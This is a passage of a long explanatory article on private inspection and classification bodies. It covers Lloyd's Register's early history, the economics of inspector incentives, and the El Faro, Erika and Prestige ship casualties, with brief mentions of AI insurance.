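# Private inspection and classification bodies in high-hazard industries, from ship surveyors to AI auditors

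## What private inspectors do and what gives them reason to be strict

A private inspection body is an organization outside government that examines hazardous things, such as ships, boilers, aircraft or dams, and states whether they meet a published standard. Insurers, buyers and regulators rely on these statements, often without doing their own inspections. The practice began with ships in the eighteenth century and spread to electrical goods, nuclear reactors and, more recently, AI systems.

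In February 2017 Captain David Flaherty, the US Coast Guard's chief travelling inspector, testified about an inspection of the cargo ship El Yunque. Inspectors had found extensive wastage, or steel lost to corrosion, in the plating of its ventilation trunks, the shafts that carry air below deck. According to The Maritime Executive's *El Faro's Sister Ship Scrapped After USCG Found Wastage* (2017), Flaherty alleged that the corrosion had gone on for years, possibly for longer than a full five-year survey cycle. If he was right, private surveyors had probably been aboard several times while the corrosion was present. The ship was scrapped. Flaherty linked this to the wastage, while the company attributed it to commercial reasons.

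The hearing concerned her sister ship El Faro, which sank near the Bahamas on 1 October 2015 with the loss of all 33 people aboard. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), the Commandant blamed the sinking mainly on the master's decision to sail close to a Category 3 hurricane. But he also wrote that the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), the private body that classes 92% of the US deep-draft fleet, had repeatedly missed long-standing defects or left them unresolved, and that the Coast Guard had not properly overseen ABS.

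### The terms

ABS is a classification society, a private body that writes technical rules for ships, has its surveyors physically inspect ships against them and publishes which ships meet them. A ship that passes has "class", which the society can suspend or withdraw. *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), describes the survey routine. At an annual survey, which takes between several hours and a few days, the surveyor makes a general external inspection of the hull, machinery and equipment and watches some tests. A renewal survey takes place every fifth year, can last several weeks and usually requires taking the ship out of the water. At this survey, surveyors may also measure the thickness of the steel by ultrasound. A surveyor may be aboard only once in twelve months, and checks only a sample of the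 parts most likely to corrode or crack. Between visits, the society depends on the owner to report damage.

Classification began as a service to underwriters, the people or firms that accept a risk for a premium and pay if the loss occurs. In *Classification societies and the public interest*, Smeele and Stevens trace the first societies to eighteenth-century insurers who wanted reliable information about the ships they covered or might cover. Lloyd's Register in London grew out of that demand. Governments came to rely on the same surveyors. Many flag states, the countries where ships are registered and whose law governs them, practise delegated certification, in which a regulator lets private staff make findings of compliance on its behalf. In the United States, six societies may inspect commercial ships for the Coast Guard, according to The Maritime Executive. The shipping news site gCaptain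 reports that the programme began in 1995 at the request of US shipowners, who objected to the cost of two overlapping inspections.

Outside shipping, the vocabulary comes mostly from one international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines inspection as examining a thing to determine whether it meets detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones. A first party makes, owns or provides the thing, and a second party, such as a buyer, has a user's interest in it. Third-party inspection is done by a body that is neither of these. Certification is such a body's written statement that a thing or organisation meets a named standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that an inspecting or certifying body is itself competent, impartial and consistent.

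The standard defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and the definition does not mention who pays the fee. A consultant whom the operator hires and controls counts as the first party, but a firm that the operator hires and does not control can count as a third party, even if most of its income comes from that operator. The standard defines impartiality separately, as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, and a firm can meet the definition of independence without being very impartial.

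None of these statements is a guarantee. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee. IACS says that a class certificate attests only that a ship complies with the classification society's own rules. It does not warrant that the ship is safe or seaworthy, because the society has no control over how the owner crews and maintains the ship between surveys. This disclaimer fairly describes what a yearly visit can establish, but it also makes it harder to hold the surveyor to account afterwards.

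### Why anyone needs an inspector

A ship's owner knows how rusty the ship is, and the person chartering it does not. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show what such a gap can do to a market. Suppose the quality x of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so both could gain from a sale. But the buyer cannot see x. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, and the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to the buyer. The average car is worth less than its price at every price, so nobody trades.

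Trade resumes if buyers and sellers both know the quality, or if they are equally ignorant of it, so the damage comes from the difference in knowledge. An inspector whom buyers believe can remove that difference, and Akerlof expected private institutions to arise to do this kind of work. He also warned that they would tend to be few and large, and that their power could itself do harm. Ship classification is concentrated in this way, with the members of IACS classing more than 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade.

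Someone who buys a bad car suffers most of the consequences, but when a boiler bursts or a dam fails, much of the harm falls on workers and neighbours who took no part in the sale. Buyer and seller may then both be content with a lax inspection that keeps the price down, so a market for inspection can work well for the people who pay for it and still leave everyone else badly protected.

Insurers have a reason to want accidents prevented, but insurance also creates two problems. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss, as when a factory owner with full fire cover puts off repairing the sprinklers. Adverse selection is the tendency of the worst risks to seek cover most when the insurer cannot tell good risks from bad. If the premium is set for the average ship, for example, the owner of a leaking ship is the most eager to buy cover. *Moral Dimensions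 of Moral Hazards* also gives a broader definition of moral hazard, which includes anyone with little economic reason to guard against a risk because someone else will bear the consequences. That definition would include an uninsured dam owner with poor villages downstream.

Insurers understood both problems long before economists modelled them. Financial History (2011) mentions a Kentucky company that was reminding its agents about adverse selection in 1852, decades before the term was in general use. Akerlof thought adverse selection explained why older Americans struggled to buy medical cover, since each rise in the premium drove away the healthier applicants. He cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. He claimed only that the figures did not contradict this explanation, which is about right, as insurers may simply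 have turned older people down.

An inspection before the policy starts lets the insurer refuse the worst risks or charge more to cover them, and later inspections show whether the owner has stopped taking care.

### Two conditions

Whether an inspector will be strict depends partly on money, and a little algebra shows how. The figures that follow are invented.

Take first insurer-backed inspection, in which the party that will pay for the loss does the inspecting or pays for it. Let p0 be the chance of an accident during the policy without inspection, p1 the chance with it, L the loss the insurer would pay, and c the cost of inspecting. The insurer gains from inspecting when

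c < (p0 − p1) × L.

Suppose inspection cuts a plant's yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and an accident would cost the insurer $10 million. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000, so a yearly programme of visits is worth paying for at $40,000 but not at $150,000. This calculation somewhat understates the value of inspection because it leaves out what the insurer gains by turning bad risks away. It also assumes that the operator fixes the faults the inspector finds. If the operator fixes nothing, p1 equals p0 and the visits prevent no accidents. Steam-boiler insurers, which began sending out engineers in the nineteenth century, are the clearest example of firms that face this calculation.

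L stands for the claim, not the harm, so an insurer can lower it by making accidents rarer or by making them harder to sue over. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes an example from cyber insurance, where insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Trout works for a company that sells insurance against AI risks and argues for insurers as regulators, so the admission carries some weight.

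He also argues that insurance can reduce harm where the operator had too little reason to take care even before being insured, in reply to sceptics who say that an insurer's inspections only offset the carelessness its own policies caused. A householder who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but earns nothing for doing so, whereas a company that insures the whole street gets most of the benefit. This seems right, provided that the insurer also covers the neighbours or the law makes the operator liable for harm to them.

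Client-pays inspection is an arrangement in which the inspected party chooses and pays its inspector. Now suppose the inspector has found a plant that ought to fail. Let F be the future fees that the inspector would lose by saying so, q the chance that a false pass later comes to light, and P the penalty if it does, counting fines, damages and lost business. The inspector gains from passing the bad plant when

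F > q × P.

Suppose the inspector gains $150,000 (F) by passing the plant and faces a penalty of $5 million (P) if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the expected penalty is $50,000, and the inspector is $100,000 better off passing the plant. At 5%, the expected penalty is $250,000, and the inspector is $100,000 worse off. The inspector breaks even when the chance of exposure is F/P, or 3%. The plant and the inspector's skill are the same in both cases.

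The value of q is probably low. Most bad plants do not fail in any given year. When one does, investigators have to trace the failure to a fault that was visible during the inspection and show that the inspector should have seen it, even though the inspector examined only a sample and relied on the owner to disclose the rest. In the case of El Yunque, nobody could ask who had missed the corrosion until Coast Guard inspectors found it. An insurer, by contrast, pays for the accident whether or not anyone discovers whose mistake it was.

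The condition counts only money. Many inspectors would refuse to sign a false report at any price, and a body whose certificates buyers trust can charge more for them, which gives it a reason to protect its name. Competition works against strictness if the client can easily move to a more obliging firm, because the threat to F is then real. The client has little to gain by leaving if every inspector must apply the same rules with the same rigour. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested how much influence the payer has in practice by changing who paid the auditor.

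### The limit set by an insurer's capital

The insurer's condition has a flaw that shows up only for very large accidents. An insurer with capital K cannot lose more than K. If the loss is greater, the insurer goes bankrupt and somebody else bears the remainder. What it has at stake is therefore the smaller of the two amounts, min(L, K), and the condition becomes

c < (p0 − p1) × min(L, K).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an accident would do $20 billion of damage, that inspection would cut its yearly chance from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and that the insurer has $500 million. The inspection prevents an expected $2 million of damage a year, but the insurer saves only 0.0001 × $500 million, or $50,000. If the inspection costs $300,000, it is well worth doing for everyone taken together, but the insurer would lose $250,000 by doing it. Doubling the damage to $40 billion would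 not change the insurer's saving. Most policies also cap what the insurer will pay, and if the cap is below K, it replaces K in the calculation. For a client-paid inspector, P is likewise limited to what the inspector owns.

A tail risk is a very unlikely loss so large that it exceeds what an insurer or firm could pay. Insurers who notice such risks often avoid covering them. Trout writes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped offering it, and that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy as much cover as they need. He still thinks insurers are well suited to handling this kind of risk. Pooling does little to make a rare and enormous loss manageable, so an insurer with a serious stake in one has to model it, monitor its policyholders and require safeguards. This argument holds as long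 as the stake is serious. In the example above, the insurer stands to lose everything it has, but that is only one fortieth of the damage.

### What to ask of an inspection body

Anyone judging a private inspector can get a long way with five questions:

- What event or interest founded it? A body that underwriters set up to protect their own money starts with a different purpose from one that an industry set up after a disaster to keep the regulator away.
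- What is its routine work? A reader of documents will miss things that a person with an ultrasonic gauge will find, and will cost less.
- Who pays it, and can the payer choose another?
- Who bears the loss when it is wrong, and up to what amount?
- What power does it have to force a repair?

A ship surveyor who finds serious corrosion sets a condition of class, a demand for a specified repair by a specified date. If the owner ignores it, the classification society can suspend or withdraw the ship's class certificate. The society cannot make the repair itself or hold the ship in port, so the threat works to the extent that insurers, charterers and flag states turn away ships without class and rival societies refuse to accept the ship unrepaired.

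## How ship classification began: Lloyd's Register, 1760 to 1834

The first ship classes were grades in a private register. Underwriters in eighteenth-century London paid for it and tried to keep shipowners, and even other underwriters, from reading it. During the nineteenth century, shipowners gained a share in running the register and began paying for its surveys.

Edward Lloyd kept a coffee house in the City of London, where people in shipping met to hear news and buy and sell ships. Wright and Fayle's *A History of Lloyd's* (1928) shows that he had little to do with insurance. Marine underwriters made the house their headquarters only after 1720, some years after his death.

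Two separate institutions grew out of their custom and still carry his name. Lloyd's is an insurance market where individual members accept risks. Lloyd's Register surveys ships and has never been part of that market. In its early days the register society had its own committee and offices, but it had close ties to the market. All its members were underwriters, the coffee house's managers collected its subscriptions, and in 1798 five of the eleven men on its committee also sat on the committee of Lloyd's.

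The register society dated its own founding to 1760 in a circular it issued in 1829, and the oldest surviving register book is dated 1764 to 1766. Before the register existed, underwriters had to inspect a ship themselves or trust second-hand reports of its condition, according to the University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. John Weskett, writing about insurance in 1781, said that the register served to prevent or expose deceptions about a ship's build, age and repairs. Akerlof later described the same gap in knowledge in the market for used cars.

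A member who let an outsider glance at the book had to pay a fine, even if the outsider belonged to Lloyd's. The rule was probably meant to protect subscriptions, which paid for the surveyors, since an underwriter who could read a friend's copy had little reason to subscribe.

### The grades and a real entry

The 1764 book graded each ship's hull A, E, I, O or U, with A the best. It graded equipment, such as rigging, anchors and cables, G, M or B for good, middling or bad, so the best ships were rated AG. The society tried small letters and numbers in 1768, and in 1775 it went back to the vowels for hulls but graded equipment from 1 to 4. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping*, "A1" first appeared with this change.

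Wright and Fayle reproduce a page of the 1775–76 book. The columns have no headings, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *18th century Register Books*, a guide from the charity that owns Lloyd's Register, makes it possible to read them. These are the main parts of one entry:

| In the book | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Prosperity S | The vessel's name, and S for a ship-rigged vessel |
| Js Clifton | The master |
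| 400 | Tonnage |
| Philadel. 73 | Built in Philadelphia in 1773 |
| W M'Culoch | The main owner |
| Jamai. | Trading to Jamaica |
| A.1 | Best grade of hull, best grade of equipment |

An underwriter who had never seen the Prosperity could learn from this line that she was about two years old and in the best condition the society recognised. The Providence, listed further down the page, was a 90-ton ship built at Yarmouth. Her year of build is given only as "old", meaning the society did not know it. Her grade is I2, for a third-grade hull with second-grade equipment, and an underwriter would presumably have charged more to insure her or declined. The entry gives no reasons for the grade, so the reader had to trust the surveyor.

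It is hard to judge how much trust the surveyors deserved. *The Lloyd's Register Archive*, by Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, reports that the society's administrative records from before 1834 have disappeared, reputedly in the fire that destroyed the Royal Exchange in 1838. The register books survive, but they reveal little about how many surveyors the society employed then, how it supervised them or how long they spent aboard a ship. The insurance market's minute books survived the fire and supply some of the evidence for what happened next.

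### Two rival books

In 1797 the society changed its grading so that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship from another British port could stay there for only eight. More than 40% of that year's new ships came from those other ports. Shipowners complained that older ships lost their grade even when they were in good repair.

A rule based on age and place of build is easy to apply, because a clerk can mostly work out a ship's class without sending anyone to inspect it. But it weakens the incentive to repair older ships. Once a Whitby ship had passed its eighth year, its owner could not regain the first class by repairing it.

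The shipowners started their own register. The committee of Lloyd's was indignant, and in March 1798 it forbade the coffee house's managers to keep the new book's subscription list at the bar. The first edition came out in 1799. People called the new register the Red Book, after its cover, and the underwriters' register became known as the Green Book. The Red Book cost eight guineas a year against the Green Book's twelve (a guinea was £1.05), and its publishers were less strict about secrecy. By 1800 the Red Book had 125 subscribers and the Green Book had 233. Most ships appeared in both registers.

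Critics accused the Red Book of currying favour with shipowners by grading too leniently. Wilcox and colleagues' count of its grades only partly supports the charge. In 1833, 98% of the ships in the Red Book were in its top two classes, both for ships deemed fit to carry cargo that seawater would spoil. But the share in the very top class had fallen from 53% in 1809 to 37% in 1833, whereas increasingly lenient first-class grading would probably have raised it. The Red Book also kept much of the principle that its founders had attacked. A new ship's years in the first class depended on where it was built and from what timber, and ranged from twelve for Indian teak to four for Nova Scotian fir.

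Both societies were now paying to grade largely the same ships for a few hundred readers in total. The society behind the Green Book cut the price to eight guineas in 1810, lost about £500 a year for two decades, and raised the price to ten guineas in 1829. By 1833 the book had 163 subscribers and the society had £1,000 left. The Red Book had 75 subscribers, and shipowners were keeping it going with their own money.

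Subscriptions to the registers were falling, and there were complaints that standards varied from port to port and that nobody supervised the surveyors properly. The University of Oxford's case study concludes that competition had made the registers less accurate. That may be right, but this evidence shows only that customers had lost confidence. Showing that the grades had become less accurate would require comparing them with the record of wrecks.

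### The merger of 1834

John Marshall, a London shipowner, began trying to unite the two registers in 1823. A public meeting in January 1824 resolved that the existing system encouraged people to build inferior ships and prevented essential repairs. The committee of Lloyd's did not want to take part in Marshall's inquiry. According to Wright and Fayle, its main argument was that reforms shipowners wanted were unlikely to benefit underwriters. The members of Lloyd's overruled the committee by 352 votes to 327. The inquiry reported in 1826, but it assumed that an efficient register would need a government subsidy, which the Board of Trade would not provide. The two societies agreed to merge only in 1833, when they would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

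Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping was formally established on 21 October 1834. Shipowners, the underwriters who insured ships and the merchants who hired them now governed the register together. Each group had eight seats on its twenty-four-member committee, while the people who sailed in the ships had none. The first chairman, David Carruthers, belonged both to Lloyd's and to the General Shipowners' Society.

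The society's first rules, published that year, required surveyors to inspect a new ship at three stages of construction. They set out four grades of hull:

- A was for ships that had not passed a prescribed age and were in the highest state of repair. They could carry any cargo anywhere.
- Æ was for ships past that age but still fit to carry perishable cargo. To keep the grade they needed regular surveys.
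- E was for ships fit to go anywhere, but only with cargo that seawater would not damage.
- I was for ships fit to carry that kind of cargo on short voyages within Europe.

The equipment grade was 1 or 2. Age still counted, but a ship that reached its age limit could now keep its A if the owner paid for a thorough restoration, so owners were again rewarded for repairs.

The society also refused to carry over the old grades and required a new survey of every existing ship. From 1839 it dropped any ship that had not had one. Of the 10,204 ships in the 1839 book, 17% had no class. Of the ships with a class, 88% were in the two grades fit for perishable cargo, compared with 98% in the last Red Book. This suggests that the new surveys were stricter, though the comparison is rough because the two systems' grades match only approximately and the Red Book did not list ships without a class.

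According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Lists of Surveyors*, the society had 63 surveyors in its first year, all at ports in the United Kingdom. Thirteen were "exclusive" surveyors, who worked only for the society. By 1840, the surveyors and their successors had surveyed 15,000 ships under the rules, according to the University of Glasgow's *Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. If their number stayed about the same, each surveyed roughly 40 ships a year on average.

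A surveyor now wrote a report on the ship's timbers, fastenings, masts, sails, rigging, anchors and cables, commented on the materials and workmanship, and gave an opinion on the ship's class. A committee in London then decided the class. Lloyd's Register Foundation records, for example, that on 13 November 1834 the committee considered a report from the Clyde on a 299-ton cargo ship built at Port Glasgow in 1818.

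The society took other precautions against favouritism. It barred surveyors from investing in ships they inspected and often moved them between ports to keep them from growing too close to local shipbuilders. It also paid the exclusive surveyors an average of £150 to £200 a year, when a skilled worker in the city earned about £50. From 1840 a visiting committee of senior officials toured the ports to check the surveyors' work.

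### Who paid for the surveys

In the eighteenth century, readers paid for the ship registers. Around 1800, neither of the societies that published them charged shipbuilders for including their ships. The Green Book was a form of insurer-backed inspection, because the members who funded it were all underwriters and bore the losses when ships sank.

By the end of the nineteenth century, owners were paying to have their ships classed. The key to Lloyd's Register's 1896 register book listed "non-payment of fees" as one reason a ship might have lost its class. It is not clear when the change happened. The minutes of the society's finance sub-committee would probably show when, but Wilcox and colleagues found that they no longer exist.

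The surviving figures suggest that the change began early. In 1834 the society had 721 subscribers, three times as many as the two old books had together in 1833, but most of them paid only three guineas. Four insurance companies also agreed to pay 100 guineas each. If these payments were in addition to the 721 subscriptions, the total was about £2,700. The principal surveyor earned £500, and the thirteen exclusive surveyors together earned £1,950 to £2,600. Subscriptions could therefore cover roughly these fourteen salaries, leaving little or nothing for printing, clerks and the other fifty surveyors. The society must have had another source of money, most likely survey fees.

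The two books had competed for readers, but a register funded by owners' fees must also compete for ships, which can create pressure to be lenient. Lloyd's Register had underwriters on its committee to resist that pressure. For much of the century it had few competitors, and it usually absorbed those that appeared. Critics who thought it too slow to accept iron ships founded the Liverpool Underwriters' Registry for Iron Vessels in 1862, and Lloyd's Register took it over in 1885.

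Lloyd's Register was cautious about new materials. It listed its first iron ships as "experimental" in 1838 and issued rules for them only in 1855. In 1863 it declined to class a steel ship because its surveyors thought the metal brittle, but it began classing steel ships four years later. By 1888, according to the University of Oxford, Lloyd's Register classed 58% of the world's shipping capacity, and many governments exempted its ships from their own inspections.

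Competition from laxer firms could undermine trust in testing, as it did with anchor cables. In 1864 Parliament required ships' cables to pass tests that Lloyd's Register had devised. Less scrupulous testing firms soon appeared, and in 1871 the Board of Trade asked Lloyd's Register to take over the testing because it could find no one else it trusted to be impartial.

### Societies in other countries

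Insurers also started the next important society. Two underwriters and an insurance broker founded Bureau Veritas in Antwerp in 1828, while the London registers were failing, to give insurers information about ships and premiums. The American Bureau of Shipping began in New York in 1862 under the president of a marine insurance company. At first it certified captains and other officers, whom a modern class certificate does not cover. Other societies began in Italy in 1861, Norway in 1864, Germany in 1867 and Japan in 1899.

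### Plimsoll and the load line

Samuel Plimsoll, a Member of Parliament who campaigned for sailors' safety in the 1870s, objected that insurance let owners profit from unsafe ships. An owner could overload an old ship and insure it for more than it was worth. The owner of a hypothetical ship worth £8,000 and insured for £12,000 would gain £4,000 from its sinking, even if the crew died.

Underwriters paid the claims, but each had less reason to put a stop to this because they usually shared a policy. In an 1824 debate, the MP Thomas Fowell Buxton, who was attacking Lloyd's, imagined twenty-five or thirty underwriters on a single policy. With thirty equal shares, each would lose £400 on the ship in the example, and an investigation could easily cost more than that.

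Classification did not solve the problem either, because a sound ship can still sink if it carries too much. Lloyd's Register had a rule of thumb, known as Lloyd's Rule, that a ship should have three inches of freeboard (the height of the upper deck above the waterline) for every foot of depth in the hold. A ship with a hold 20 feet deep would need 5 feet of freeboard.

The society's surveyors told a royal commission in 1873 that freeboard rules were necessary to save lives, and in 1874 the society made freeboard a condition of staying in the register. Many owners resented losing the cargo space. The owners of one steamer sued in 1878 after the society suspended the ship's class, but they lost. The judge held that the society's chief duty was "not to shipowners, but to the public" who relied on its classification.

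Suspension could hurt only owners who wanted their ships classed, so Parliament had to legislate to reach the rest. An Act of 1876 required owners to paint a load line on the hull, showing how deep the ship could safely sit in the water, but let them choose where to put it. In 1890 Parliament removed that choice by making freeboard rules compulsory, and it authorised Lloyd's Register and two other bodies to survey ships for the purpose. Owners could still insure a ship for more than it was worth, but overloading was now illegal, and anyone on the quay could see whether the line was under water.

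## Ship classification under commercial pressure: the Erika and the Prestige

Only someone who climbs into a ship's tanks can see how much sound steel is left inside. The tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, and the tanker Prestige sank off north-western Spain in November 2002. Both ships were more than twenty years old, and their fuel oil polluted the coast. Both held valid class from leading classification societies, whose surveyors had been aboard within the previous six months. Shipowners had been paying for such surveys since the nineteenth century, and after the two sinkings the courts had to decide what duties surveyors owe to people other than the shipowners who pay them.

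### Gaining class and losing it

According to IACS, a classification society begins by comparing a ship's design drawings with its rules, a step called plan approval. Surveyors then visit the factories that make the steel, engines and castings, check at the shipyard that the builder is following the approved drawings, and attend the sea trials. If they are satisfied, the society issues a class certificate, which the owner must renew every five years.

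An intermediate survey takes place about halfway between renewals. On an older ship, it may require a dry dock and measurements of the steel. The owner must also have a surveyor examine the outside of the hull twice in five years, no more than 36 months apart. The checks become more demanding as the ship ages.

A technician measures a plate's thickness by holding an ultrasonic probe against it, then compares the reading with the original thickness. A plate that was 16 mm thick and now measures 12 mm has lost 25%. A tanker has too much steel to measure in full, so the findings depend heavily on where the rules and the surveyor require measurements.

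Deadlines give the society much of its power. If a certificate's anniversary falls on 15 April, for example, the surveyor can do the annual survey at any time from 16 January to 15 July. If the owner misses the last day, suspension is automatic. The society may also suspend class if the owner ignores a condition of class, fails to call a surveyor after finding damage, or sends the ship to sea overloaded. After six months of suspension, it withdraws class. But the society may agree to postpone a condition before its deadline passes, so the owner has room to negotiate.

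Losing class is serious partly because the society that classes a ship often also issues its safety certificates on behalf of the flag state. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires ships to meet the structural and mechanical rules of a recognised society or an equivalent national standard. When a society suspends class, it notifies the flag state, which generally cancels the ship's construction and equipment certificates.

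*Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (Livingston, 2012), a US appeals court's ruling on the Prestige, notes that surveyors typically do both kinds of work at the same time. The owner pays for both, so the classification society has a commercial interest in keeping the owner as a customer. IACS describes a classification society as having no commercial interest in owning, building, repairing or insuring ships, which may be true of its shareholdings.

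### The Erika's last surveys

The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by France's permanent commission of enquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM), traces the ship's decline. The Erika was built in Japan in 1975 and in 24 years had eight names, three flags, four managers and four classification societies, all IACS members. The Japanese society ClassNK classed her until 1980, ABS until 1993, Bureau Veritas until 1998 and the Italian society RINA after that. The commission could not establish with certainty who ultimately owned her.

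The Erika often carried heavy fuel oil, which is among the most polluting oil cargoes and among those that least require tanks in good condition. Of the ships that the major European operators used for such cargoes, 49% were more than 20 years old. CPEM concluded that freight rates in this trade covered an owner's costs only if the owner drastically cut spending, especially on maintenance.

The Erika's weak point was a pair of side tanks, both numbered 2, in the forward half of the ship. They had been built to carry oil, which protects steel from rust. In the early 1990s her owners converted them to hold only ballast, the sea water that steadies an empty tanker. The salt water and the heat of the cargo next door then corroded steel that had lost almost all its protective coating. Surveyors saw the damage several times:

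| Date | Survey | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | Five-yearly survey | Vital parts of the structure had lost 10% or more of their thickness |
| April 1997 | Extra survey by Bureau Veritas | The No. 2 tanks were in unacceptable condition, with losses of up to 19%, and parts of several frames needed replacing |
| February 1998 | RINA's inspection before accepting the ship | Deck plating had lost 18% to 68%, with holes in places, and frames in the No. 2 tanks had cracked |
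| June to August 1998 | RINA's five-yearly survey | Deck plating had lost 14% to 16% on average and up to 26% in places |
| November 1999 | RINA's annual survey | Deck stiffeners in the No. 2 tanks had become thinner, but nobody measured them |

In February 1998, RINA's surveyor judged the Erika unacceptable without major repairs, and the ship's manager postponed the move from Bureau Veritas to RINA. When the ship's Bureau Veritas certificate was about to expire in June, Bureau Veritas extended it for a few days so that the ship could sail empty to a repair yard in Montenegro. RINA took over its classification on 24 June, while it was at the yard.

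An owner and a society normally begin planning a five-yearly survey almost a year ahead, but here they had no time to do so. The technicians measured the steel's thickness at about 7,000 points, which CPEM considered too few for a ship of her size, and RINA's surveyor was not always present while the yard worked. The yard replaced 100 tonnes of steel. Some of the new deck plates were 12 mm thick, the same as a 16 mm original that had lost a quarter of its steel. RINA's own report recorded the 12 mm figure, but RINA still gave the ship its highest class.

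The period for her 1999 annual survey ended on 15 November. RINA had examined the engines in August, but its surveyor did not inspect the ballast tanks until 22 to 24 November, at least a week late. He asked for new measurements by the end of January 2000. CPEM found it worrying that a routine annual survey had led to such a demand. A measuring firm apparently came aboard at the next port but postponed the work because it lacked some equipment.

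### How she broke up

The Erika left Dunkirk on 8 December with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Three days later, in a gale in the Bay of Biscay, she began to list. CPEM concluded that a bulkhead had cracked, letting oil from a cargo tank leak into the starboard No. 2 ballast tank. The tank's frames then buckled, and early the next morning part of the ship's side tore away. At about 8.20 she broke in two. French naval helicopters rescued all 26 crew.

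CPEM's calculations help explain how a ship could pass a survey and still break up. They indicated that the hull, with the thicknesses measured in 1998, could withstand the sea it met if all its parts were still properly joined. In the section that failed, waves would have compressed the deck with a stress of up to 92 megapascals. A deck panel would buckle at 155 megapascals with all its stiffeners attached, but at only 43 if one stiffener had come away.

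The commission did not think this had happened in the deck, where the yard had renewed many stiffeners, but the same reasoning applies to the bulkhead. A surveyor who looks mainly at average thickness could miss a single failed weld, and some welds on steel recovered from the wreck had corroded away.

CPEM wrote that by the ship's last hours "nothing could have prevented the disaster". RINA's own investigation put more weight on the response at sea, finding that a crack low in the hull had been misjudged and mishandled, according to Marine Link's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. The master did not follow his emergency plan, but CPEM considered this secondary to the state of the ship. Experts appointed by the French courts also held RINA's surveys partly responsible. According to ITIC, an insurer of transport firms, they thought the corrosion was far beyond what a classification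 society should accept and that RINA should have been able to detect it in 1999.

### Fifteen other inspections

Under port state control, a country's authorities inspect foreign ships that call at its ports. Between April 1996 and November 1999, these inspectors examined the Erika eight times and detained her twice, once in Poland and once in the Netherlands. They noted corrosion on two visits. The last inspection, a month before she sank, covered only her papers and equipment.

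Oil companies also inspect tankers before hiring them, and their inspectors visited the Erika seven times in her final year. CPEM thought these inspectors competent and conscientious, and some stayed aboard for ten hours or more. But neither they nor the port inspectors examined the structure inside the ballast tanks, because tankers in port are usually loading or unloading, which makes the tanks hard to enter. They relied on the crew's descriptions and the society's records. BP Amoco's inspector even noted the 26% loss of thickness recorded in 1998, and his report made approval conditional on the owner correcting a list of deficiencies.

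The master relied on RINA too. He knew that the No. 2 tanks were heavily corroded, but also that the ship had recently had a major survey and held RINA's highest class. So the fifteen inspections provided much less independent checking than one might expect from their number.

Malta, the flag state, had delegated the issuing of its certificates to the same society, RINA. A private company carried out Malta's own survey in May 1999, and the owners paid for it. In August 1999 RINA found serious failings in how the Erika's manager, Panship, ran its safety system, and recommended that Malta suspend the company's safety certificate. RINA could not suspend the certificate itself, and Malta did not act.

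### Moving to another society

Class-hopping means moving a ship to another society to escape repairs or a strict surveyor. It makes the client-pays condition a source of commercial pressure, since a society that insists on expensive work may lose the fees. The IACS societies had a transfer of class agreement (TOCA) to discourage class-hopping. It required the new society to take on the old one's outstanding repair demands and report back to the old society.

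The Erika's history fits the description only in part. Its owners left Bureau Veritas about a year after the society had found the ship's ballast tanks unacceptable, and just as an expensive survey fell due. But the survey was due under either society, and RINA had at first refused to accept the ship. CPEM reports that the owner changed societies on the manager's advice, but does not show that either wanted a more lenient surveyor.

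The changes of classification society also scattered knowledge of the ship. In November 1999 an inspector for Exxon noted that some drawings required for the Erika's transfer to RINA were still missing. The Erika was one of eight ships built to the same design, most of which had suffered structural problems. Between them the eight had used seven societies, all members of IACS, which had not shared what they knew. On one sister ship, the Fenerbahce, a survey in 2000 led to the replacement of 650 tonnes of steel, six and a half times as much as the Erika had received in 1998. Marine Link reports that RINA said it had acted correctly, although it had not gathered information about the sister ships.

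CPEM recommended that when a ship moves to another classification society, the old society should hand over its complete file. It also recommended that societies warn one another about serious problems in ships of the same type. Societies still have formal procedures for transfers. The rules of the Turkish society Türk Loydu (2024), for example, include a procedure for transferring class and another for suspending the class of ships whose surveys or repairs are overdue.

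RINA became stricter after the Erika sank. It withdrew class from 22 ships in the first three months of 2000, according to Marine Link's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000). A spokesman said the owners had been unwilling or unable to meet its standards. The checks that led to the withdrawals began only after the sinking, so RINA could probably have identified at least some of these ships earlier. Its reputation was now at stake, and the fees from 22 ships may have seemed small by comparison.

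### The Prestige

ABS classed the Prestige from her launch in 1976 until she sank, so a change of classification society cannot explain her loss. ABS did her last five-yearly survey at Guangzhou, China, in April and May 2001 and, after repairs, renewed her certificate for five years. Another ABS surveyor passed her in the United Arab Emirates in May 2002, again after repairs. On 13 November her structure failed, and six days later she sank 140 miles from the Spanish coast. ITIC notes that she had sought refuge in a Spanish port, but the authorities had ordered her towed out to sea.

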